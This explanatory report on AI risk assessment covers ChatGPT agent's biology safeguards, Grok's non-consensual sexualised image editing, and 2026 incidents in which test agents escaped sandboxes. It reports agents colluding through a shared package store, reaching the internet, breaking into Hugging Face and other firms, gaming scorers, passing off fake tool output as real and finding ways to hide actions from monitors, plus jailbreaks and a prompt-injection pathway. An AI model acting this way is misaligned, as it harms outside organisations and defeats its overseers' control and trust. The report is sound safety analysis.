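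Under OpenAI's framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it treated the launch as "High" in the combined biology and chemistry category and activated the corresponding safeguards.

The test results alone were inconclusive. The agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. It scored higher than any other model at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but still below the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found it roughly equal to o3 on tasks that don't depend much on finding and combining sources, and better on those that do. On ten very hard questions that required extensive literature searches, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The sample was small, and SecureBio chose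 the questions because o3 usually failed them. Still, its testers thought that the ability to search and combine sources gave the agent some new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that improvements that looked minor individually could together push a model over it. This reasoning avoids the "boiling frog" problem of comparing each release only with the one before.

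The company then designed its safeguards by first working out how the harm could happen. With outside experts, it described two pathways, one in which the model helps novices acquire or make known biological threats and use them, and one in which it helps experts create, modify and use them. The company divided the work of making a weapon into stages and looked for steps that an attacker couldn't skip and that AI would help with most. It used these steps to define categories of forbidden and restricted content, and used the categories to train the model and build a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology, and a second model decides whether the user may see it.

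OpenAI also tested these safeguards. The second model caught 84% of the dangerous content in a set of deliberately difficult examples. The UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that each got past the safeguards across a range of questions, and OpenAI says it patched them all. Readers can trace the biology risk from an attacker to a test result much further than they can in Meta's hacking entry, although OpenAI doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. OpenAI kept some details in an internal report because they could help attackers.

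### Where the card is thin

The other hazards got less attention. Human red-teaming covered only biology and prompt injection. The evidence on accidental sharing of private data is the eight manual tests. An agent that leaked data in 31% of such tasks would still pass all eight about one time in 20 (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05), so passing them doesn't rule out a fairly high failure rate.

Some tests also don't match the product or the scenario. For cybersecurity, OpenAI focused on results without web browsing, because the model might otherwise look up answers to published puzzles. This is a reasonable way to measure skill, but the product has a browser, and anyone misusing it would have one too.

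The mismatch in biology is more serious. OpenAI expects an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questioning, but it tested novices with 60-minute quizzes about anthrax and abrin, a plant toxin. Participants averaged 50.5% on abrin with the agent and 44.7% without it, and scored about the same on anthrax either way. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect. The results make one unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one. An hour-long quiz is also too short to show much about whether users could gradually extract dangerous information over many sessions, but OpenAI cites the test as evidence that they couldn't.

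SecureBio also found that when the agent couldn't run some biological design software, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as results from the real tool. Someone who asks the agent for a spreadsheet of test results could be misled in the same way. OpenAI reports the finding in the biology section but doesn't connect it to the product's three hazards, so in inventory terms it has no disposition.

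The forum post *ChatGPT Agent* criticises OpenAI for leaving misalignment out of the system card and for not stating clearly whether its security controls meet its own "High" standard. Leaving out misalignment matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent can act on goals its developer didn't intend.

OpenAI says it may revisit three of the launch safeguards: limiting the terminal, pausing on sensitive sites, and switching off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each helped justify the release, and relaxing any of them would change the product OpenAI assessed. The company doesn't say what new tests it would run before relaxing them.

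### Grok's image editing

X had used Grok since 2024 for tasks including generating text and images, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). On 29 December 2025, The Independent reports, X began offering users a feature for altering real photographs. It could remove people's clothes or put them in sexual poses, and users needed only a picture and a few words. Grok posted many of the results in its public replies, where anyone could see them, including the person pictured.

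The number of images is uncertain, but two organisations estimated it using different methods. In *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, or 41% of its image posts. The newspaper ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand.

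The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. If the sample is representative, Grok produced about 3 million such images in that period. CCDH counted images of men and children as well as women and covered two more days, which partly explains its higher figure.

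With a sample that large, chance would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. The bigger uncertainty is how many of the images show real people. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH didn't look at the prompts. Its figure therefore mixes edited photographs of real people with images of people who don't exist. The best available estimate is at least 1.8 million sexualised images, of which an unknown but probably large share showed real people without their consent.

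CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. This figure is less precise because it is based on roughly 100 images in the sample, and it does not establish whether each image meets a legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

X first limited the feature to paying users, on 8 or 9 January depending on the report. Engadget argued that this only made it a premium feature. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions on editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", which also apply to paying users, according to the announcement quoted in PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*. That wording is close to a usable hazard entry, and someone could have written it before the launch.

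The restrictions don't appear to have fully worked. Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*.

### What xAI's framework covered

The framework in force when X launched the feature dates from 20 August 2025 (xAI, 2025). It covers malicious use and loss of control. Under malicious use, it concentrates on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and its filters on prompts and answers screen for the same subjects. SaferAI ranked the framework joint fourth of twelve for identifying risks, although it contains nothing about sexual images.

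xAI did have a general rule that its models should decline requests showing clear intent to commit crimes that risk severe harm to others. A request to undress a child could fall under it, but the framework includes no test or threshold for image editing. xAI may have handled such harms under other policies, as many developers do.

The framework discusses X as a safeguard. xAI says that putting Grok on a public platform lets it watch how people use the model and respond rapidly to risks. This has some merit, because outsiders did spot the abuse quickly, but the public visibility that helped them notice it was also much of the harm. According to the New York Times' figure of 1.8 million images in nine days, Grok was posting about 200,000 a day, so even a response within 24 hours could have come after about 200,000 images had been posted.

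xAI (2025) replaced the framework on 30 December, the day after the launch. The new version has the same two categories and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, which also leaves out sexual images. The company's June 2026 framework follows the EU Code more closely. There, xAI (2026) adds harmful manipulation and says it may test a model again if its use, or the way xAI builds it into its systems, materially increases risk. That condition could cover another launch like this one. None of the four main risk areas does, although xAI leaves itself room to assess others.

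### The duty to assess a feature before launch

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, risk assessment starts from the deployment channel. The law's strictest duties apply to "very large online platforms", which have included X since 2023. These platforms must identify and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

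X's annual risk report would come far too late for a feature that can do this much damage in a fortnight. Before deploying a function with a critical impact on its risks, a platform must also carry out a separate assessment and send it to the European Commission. This requirement depends on how the function changes the platform's risks, so it can apply even if the underlying model is old or unremarkable. But the platform must first recognise that the function is critical, and it may well fail to do so if it hasn't thought about how the feature could be misused.

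*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, by the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), examines how X applied these duties. Vergnolle writes that none of X's three annual reports mentions Grok as a risk. She argues that X should have included it because Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. In one report, X acknowledged that people who spread child sexual abuse material try to evade its controls, but called the risk "managed" and rated it low. To protect minors, X relied mostly on checking users' ages and controlling minors' access, which does not protect a child without an account whose photograph somebody else uploads.

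### The investigation so far

On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of using Grok, and whether it should have submitted a risk assessment before launch. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the risks "seem to have materialised", but opening a case doesn't predetermine its outcome. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) explains that failures in these duties, if proven, would breach Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the DSA. X's €120 million fine in December 2025 was for other matters, such as its paid verification badges.

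Judging by its reports and announcements, X maintains that its controls were adequate before the launch and that it tightened them once the abuse became clear. The Commission had not announced a decision by early December 2026. The claims about the case at that time were as follows.

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women | Analysis by The New York Times | An estimate, broadly supported by CCDH's |
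| X left Grok out of its annual risk reports | Vergnolle's review of the reports | A finding by a scholar, not a regulator |
| X broke the law by not assessing Grok properly | The Commission's investigation | Undecided |
| Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025 | Internal documents cited by Vergnolle | Unconfirmed |
| xAI didn't use industry-standard guardrails | A legal complaint against xAI | An allegation |

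Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened its own investigation in January. By October it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties, The News International reports, and it disclosed new restrictions on Grok.

An EU ban on AI tools for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect in early December 2026. Mejor Informado's *UE prohíbe deepfakes sexuales sin consentimiento y regula apps* attributes the ban to the outrage over Grok. Vergnolle questions whether new rules are the answer when the Commission hasn't yet enforced the existing ones. She thinks X should have assessed the feature before launch. Such an assessment might have found the problem without a ban.

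### What the surface changed

Other image-editing models can also undress people in photographs. *Hugging Face*, a Swiss news agency report from July 2026, describes tests by the group AI Forensics on the nine image-editing models that the Hugging Face platform promoted most. Seven could undress people from simple text prompts. But according to the New York Times, Grok produced more sexualised images in a few days than other websites had in their collections of deepfakes. A developer that compared Grok only with what other tools could already do might have concluded that it added little risk.

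As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1% of requests to an image model produce an abusive picture. A private app with 10,000 requests a day would produce 100 such pictures, each seen by one person. A social network where editing takes seconds might get a million requests a day and produce 10,000 abusive pictures, each seen by 500 people. Daily views would rise from 100 to 5 million, a factor of 50,000. Testing the model alone would not reveal this increase, because its 1% rate is the same in both cases.

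The audience also changes the type of harm. A picture that stays on its maker's computer is a violation, but one posted under a woman's own photograph can reach her employer and family and be used to drive her off the platform. With ChatGPT agent, the important change was who could send text to the model, because anyone who writes a web page might now give it instructions.

The effort that misuse takes affects which safeguards can work. OpenAI's biology defences depend partly on the attacker needing weeks, which gives staff time to notice the account and ban it. On X, the harm was done a few seconds after the request, so banning the account afterwards came too late to protect the person in the picture. Blocking the request, or showing the result only to the person who asked for it, would have suited the hazard better.

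### A harm outside most frameworks

The Grok images seriously harmed very large numbers of people, but they fell below the threshold for catastrophe in most frontier frameworks because they didn't kill thousands of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. A developer could follow its framework fully and still launch the feature. Complying with a framework is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe to launch. The case isn't evidence that xAI assessed bioweapons badly, or that frameworks should drop their focus on extreme harms.

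The EU Code might not have required xAI to assess the risk of non-consensual sexual images, although it includes them in its examples of risks. Under the Code, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and xAI could argue that an ability found in seven of nine popular image editors isn't. It could reasonably exclude the risk from its framework on that ground, as long as it recorded who at X would assess the risk instead and checked that they had done so before the feature went live.

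## Test environments that reached real systems in 2026

Developers run their models in training and tests long before they release any feature. In the invented inventory, the test environment column had no entry for finding software flaws or for carrying out long computer tasks. In 2026, AI agents with both abilities reached the internet from real test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

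A test environment is a deployment surface because the model acts there, often with fewer safeguards than in a product. Testers measuring how well a model can hack, for example, have to switch off the filters that would stop it.

### The incidents

Most of the detail comes from the companies involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates them to between April and July. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions similar disclosures by Meta. The Straits Times'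 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) covers a later escape at OpenAI.

| Date | Company | Setting | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July | Anthropic | Hacking contests in an outside testing company's environment | Claude models broke into three organisations' systems |
| May | OpenAI | Training runs | Agents reached the internet and used other people's Hugging Face credentials |
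| 8 to 19 July | OpenAI | Hacking tests | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters |
| September | OpenAI | Research environment | A research model gained limited internet access |
| 2026 | Meta | Tests of its models | Models accessed outside organisations |

The table probably leaves out many smaller cases. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

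### How OpenAI had connected its sandboxes

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and use a flaw in a piece of software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with tools such as a command line. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

The sandboxes had no direct internet access. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes connect to Artifactory, a package store that it hosted on its own network and that could fetch packages from the internet. Each sandbox was isolated when considered on its own, but all of them shared Artifactory. Agents used it to exchange messages and, through flaws that OpenAI didn't know about, to reach the internet.

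In its technical report, OpenAI lists the risks that its network controls were meant to address, including uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into what a model does on the network. OpenAI had therefore recognised network access as a source of risk and identified part of the hazard. But its list doesn't include agents on separate tasks working together to attack an outside company.

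### Six weeks of warnings

On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. At about that time, an internal team noticed the agents' messages and their forbidden internet access.

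On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy use caused an Artifactory outage. Staff then discovered that agents had taken control of the service. They rebuilt it, fixed the flaws they knew about, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face starting on 11 July.

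That was 46 days after agents first got out and 14 days after the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. In inventory terms, OpenAI had observed a propensity in May but had not assigned it a disposition. The RAF had a similar chance to act on a warning in 2004, when a hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

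OpenAI was also slow to learn of the attack itself. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, a day after an internal alert.

### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's models were playing capture-the-flag contests, like those in Meta's hacking entry. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, had built the environment. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew it.

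The machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or its customers' data, but this setup did not protect anyone else on the internet.

Irregular had given one fictional target company a name that matched a real website's, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

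Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure in July, three months after the earliest case. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 runs would have roughly a 4% chance of causing a break-in. But the risk was spread unevenly, since four of the six runs came from the same test and hit the same company. Applying the average to every test would overstate the risk in most of them and badly understate it in that one.

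### What the companies had written beforehand

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focuses on what the company defines as severe harm, and none of these incidents came close to that level. The company said it had deliberately chosen "a high bar" and that its other safeguards also covered lesser harms.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models "deployed externally, and in some cases internally". For internal deployment, it covers only risks from getting around oversight. California's law has a similar rule on internal use. The model behind most of the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the framework would apply only if a test run counted as one of those internal cases. OpenAI (2026) published the framework on 28 May, two days after agents in its training runs had reached the internet.

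Anthropic reported hacking tests in the system card for Mythos 5, including, by its own description, two benchmarks of how well a model finds new software flaws. The card used the tests as evidence about a capability, which is a separate matter from whether running them could hurt anybody. Anthropic now admits that a test range with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". Its clearest written statement about the safeguard was the false claim in the prompt that there was no internet access.

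Part of the difficulty is that running a dangerous test does not clearly fit either of the usual categories, development and deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines development as designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards, and deployment as releasing a system to users or applying it to real-world tasks. The paper was mainly concerned with internal deployment, however.

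METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had already examined a closely related hazard. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale but couldn't make it very hard to stop, and it expected this to change within months. The July agents match the description only partly because OpenAI had started them itself, but their joint project ran for days without OpenAI's knowledge.

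The gaps at the two companies were in different places.

| Link | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Recognised by its network engineers, but on the edge of its published framework | Known as a place to gather evidence, and easy to regard as low-risk |
| Propensity | Seen in May, but its significance didn't reach the leaders who handled the July outage | Hard to see beforehand, since most of the behaviour followed from the task and the false prompt |
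| Hazard | Forbidden network traffic, but not a joint attack on an outside company | No sign of a scenario in which Claude mistakes a real company for a fictional one |
| Safeguard | Isolation that had already failed, with no monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Isolation that didn't exist |

The most important gap for OpenAI was between propensity and hazard. Its staff had seen agents cheat, leave each other messages and reach the internet, but nobody worked out what those agents might do in a hacking test. Anthropic's most important gap was in the safeguard, and a single attempt to open an outside website from the test machine might have exposed it.

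### What the August investigation found

OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many of them recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined anyway.

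The investigators trace much of this to impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that about 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the task requires. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

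Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI had also given some agents much more time to reason than its products allow, and agents with more time were more likely to join the message board. An assessor could have started from the combination of an impossible task, a great deal of time and a reward only for success, because an agent in that situation will probably try things nobody intended.

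The investigators didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's own review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and that both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and its planned fixes. The investigators had six days on site. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They say they can't rule out that the model misled them. METR wants fuller investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the fixes address it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root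 cause investigations*. The public evidence on both points comes mostly from OpenAI for now.

OpenAI used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company improved those monitors after studying the incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of what the July versions would have caught.

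Still, accurate measurement didn't require OpenAI to leave the monitors off. A monitor that only watches doesn't change the result unless someone stops the run, whereas a filter that blocks hacking would ruin a test of hacking ability.

### Pauses and new rules

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on its latest models intended for release. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in this kind of training or in a test, OpenAI now requires its reasoning to be monitored. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a severe alert that it is a false alarm. According to eWeek, monitoring requires 20% more computing, so developers have a financial reason to work out which surfaces need it.

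These changes didn't prevent the September escape, in which a research model exploited a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and, during the pause, had teams of agents try to get out of its research environment. The agents escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet, according to an OpenAI statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It added that the agents hadn't found a route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

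A test like this is much better evidence of isolation than a network diagram. But METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched every such flaw that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

In September, OpenAI also proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the documentation would amount to a safety case, though the company calls this "an aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines include these practices:

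- Several senior managers review the safety case, and each can veto the run.
- The managers in charge of the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.
- The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.
- Security testers attack every service the model could touch during training, in addition to the sandbox.
- Developers keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter.

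The first three come from IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report, and the other two from The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Testing every service within reach would have put Artifactory on the list. The veto is harder to judge because the reviewers all work for the developer, and a manager can approve the safety case without reading it, as QinetiQ's representatives did with the Nimrod's.

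The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't have directly applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during tests. They might have helped earlier, since a safety case for the May training runs would have had to explain why agents were leaving each other messages.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) closes most of this gap. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, puts testing in the research stage, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and says it "should not rely on sandboxing alone". At each stage, it judges whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, so the decision takes affordances into account.

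In early December, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared industry standards under which companies would have to show adequate safeguards before a model passes a set capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the same whether or not the model's computer has an internet connection, so it can't replace an assessment of the test environment. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

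Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised more continuous monitoring and closer checks on the companies that run tests for it, and began talks with METR about an independent review. The OECD's AI-generated summary also mentions a temporary halt in training. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to security incidents.

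### Configuration errors or an untested assumption

One interpretation is that these incidents were configuration errors, which a risk assessment can't be expected to catch. Anthropic leans toward this view, calling its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). OpenAI describes a rare and unexpected combination of events. On this view, assessors study what a model can do and what harm might follow, while engineers handle network settings.

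Assessors needed to consider what would happen if the isolation failed, whatever the cause. In a hacking test with the usual safeguards switched off, an agent instructed to break into computers could then reach real ones. No assessor could have listed the flaws in Artifactory, which were new to its own developer, and few would have predicted that hundreds of agents would divide up the work of an attack, but neither detail was necessary to identify this hazard.

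The other reading is that nobody had properly assessed whether the isolation would hold. Anthropic wrote in its own review that checking every internet path before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, which supports this reading. The evidence is stronger for OpenAI. Its isolation had failed by 26 May, and the company restarted the tests on 7 July with the isolation only partly repaired.

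Isolation is also an unusually poor assumption for this kind of test. ExploitGym measures how well a model can break into protected systems, and the test is safe only if the model can't escape its sandbox, which is itself a protected system. The better the model does, the less reason there is to trust the sandbox. A developer would therefore have to test the isolation again with each more capable model, as OpenAI now does.

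The contributing factors were already known. The EU Code's list of risk sources, published a year earlier, includes collusion between AI systems, access to tools and the level of human oversight, and both companies had signed the Code.

The second reading fits the evidence better, most clearly for OpenAI after the alert of 27 June. The first is stronger for early May, before OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' messages. It is also a reason to take care over how an assessment is done, because somebody at Anthropic filling in a form at a desk would probably have copied "no internet access" from the prompt, much as the Nimrod's assessors recorded a fire suppression system that wasn't there.

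## Two engineering methods for finding hazards, applied to AI

Safety engineers routinely ask what would happen if a statement such as "no internet access" were false. An assessor who copies that statement from a prompt has skipped the question. Engineers have two established methods for raising such questions. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), they trace chains of events that end in harm and estimate how likely each chain is. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they map who or what controls a system and look for instructions that could be dangerous. Researchers adapted both methods to frontier AI in 2025.

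The difference is easiest to see in a small invented system. A software company lets an AI agent read and change the company's code, consult internal documents and browse the web. An automatic filter checks everything the agent sends out, and an engineer on call can stop the agent.

### Event trees and fault trees

PRA relies on two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each later event that may or may not happen. In a nuclear plant, for example, the tree might start with a broken pipe, then branch on whether the emergency pumps start and whether the operators notice in time. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

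A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. Engineers write down the outcome they fear, such as a melted reactor core, then ask what could cause it and what could cause those causes. They join causes with "or" if any one of them is enough, and with "and" if all of them are needed. The two diagrams are formal versions of forward and backward tracing.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why engineers can't simply draw the same trees for an AI system. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of a power grid's generators, lines and breakers, but nobody can yet split a neural network into parts like these. An AI system may also fail in a way that nobody included in the tree. The paper therefore builds its trees from the steps that lead to a harm and doesn't try to calculate how often components break.

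### Sweeping a taxonomy for hazards

Their method starts with a taxonomy of four main categories. A risk can start in any of the first three, which are capabilities, domain knowledge (such as expertise in biology or cybersecurity) and affordances. The fourth, impact domains, covers who or what suffers the harm, from individuals to ecosystems. Four finer levels lie below these categories, ending in individual hazards. Assessors go through the taxonomy one entry at a time, covering broad groups in a quick assessment and specific aspects in a thorough one.

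They do a "bottleneck analysis" for each entry. They imagine that this aspect is as strong as it could plausibly become in the system, hold everything else constant, and ask what harm becomes possible. Unrestricted web access would let the software company's agent send code anywhere, and expert knowledge of cybersecurity would let it notice passwords left in an old file. This question would have made it harder to leave the row for long computer tasks empty in the first section's invented inventory.

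Assessors also consider whether each aspect could cause harm because the agent succeeds at something nobody wanted or because it fails at something people did want. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the first kind of harm to be more damaging, and they think many severe risks combine the two. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are an example, since they were good at breaking in but wrong about what they would gain from it.

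More thorough assessments add a matrix in which assessors check pairs of aspects for new risks. For combinations of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend starting from known and imagined threats, because there are too many combinations to check them all. They describe the whole process as sampling and accept less depth on each risk in order to cover more of them. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is sensible for a first assessment but less suitable for deciding whether a particular risk is acceptable, because that decision requires more depth.

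### One pathway with numbers

In one of the paper's examples, an attacker plants a document among the files that an AI system consults. The system retrieves the document while handling an ordinary request, follows an instruction hidden in it, and forwards sensitive data to an outsider. The paper doesn't give probabilities for this pathway. The ones below are invented for the software company and cover one year.

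| Step | Chance, given the step before |
|---|---|
| Someone plants a document in the company's store | 20% |
| The agent retrieves it | 50% |
| The agent follows the hidden instruction | 10% |
| The filter fails to stop the code from leaving | 20% |

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or a 1 in 500 chance each year.

Test results can inform some of these figures. Wisakanto and colleagues describe, as an example, testers getting past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. Assessors would treat the result as partial evidence and consider how closely the test resembled real use. If 30% were the right figure for the company's filter, the chance of a leak would rise to 0.003.

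The event tree also gives the probability that the filter catches the code, which is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.008, so there should be four of these near misses for every leak. A company that logs what its filter blocks could check its estimate against the number of near misses without waiting for a leak.

A fault tree for the same company starts from "code leaves the company" and adds other causes. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the agent pastes private code into a public bug report by mistake, and a 0.5% chance that a disgruntled employee tells it to send the code out. Any one cause is enough. If they are independent, the total is:

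1 − (0.998 × 0.99 × 0.995) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7% a year.

The planted document is the smallest of the three causes. If the assessors had overlooked bug reports, the total would have been 0.7%, and they could not have seen from the diagram that more than half of the risk was missing.

Wisakanto and colleagues ask for less exact figures than these. Assessors choose one of nine likelihood levels, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion. They choose one of six severity levels, from marginal harm to a global catastrophe, using reference points such as deaths and economic damage. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. For every scenario, assessors record their evidence and assumptions, and how much the estimate depends on them. Team members estimate separately, discuss large differences, and adopt the highest estimate that still seems justified.

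The final report card gives the highest risk level in each part of the taxonomy, so that averaging doesn't hide a severe scenario. But many small risks can add up unnoticed. If a hundred independent scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 9.5%, while the highest single figure is still 0.1%. A separate table counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so a careful reader could still notice this accumulation.

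### What nuclear engineers learned about completeness

Nuclear engineers ran into the problem of missing branches about fifty years ago. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first PRA of its kind. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an official named Hanauer asked beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study came out in 1975 to fierce criticism of its data, calculations and comparisons with other risks.

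The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates US reactors, appointed a review group in July 1977 after letters from Congressman Udall (*NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report*, 1979). Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, chaired the group of seven.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that event and fault trees were a sound method and that the regulator should use them more. They could not tell whether the study they reviewed had set the probability of a core melt too high or too low, but they were certain that its margins of error were too narrow. The study had ignored operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which raised its estimate, and had dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, which may have lowered it. Lewis later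 said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the study had "greatly understated the uncertainty".

Some experts thought this was too harsh. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, also reviewed the study and agreed with Lewis's group on most issues. But according to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, WASH-1400 understated the risk by less than a factor of 4, if at all, and more likely overstated it. By contrast, Frank von Hippel, a member of Lewis's group, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that a core melt was much rarer than operating experience had already established.

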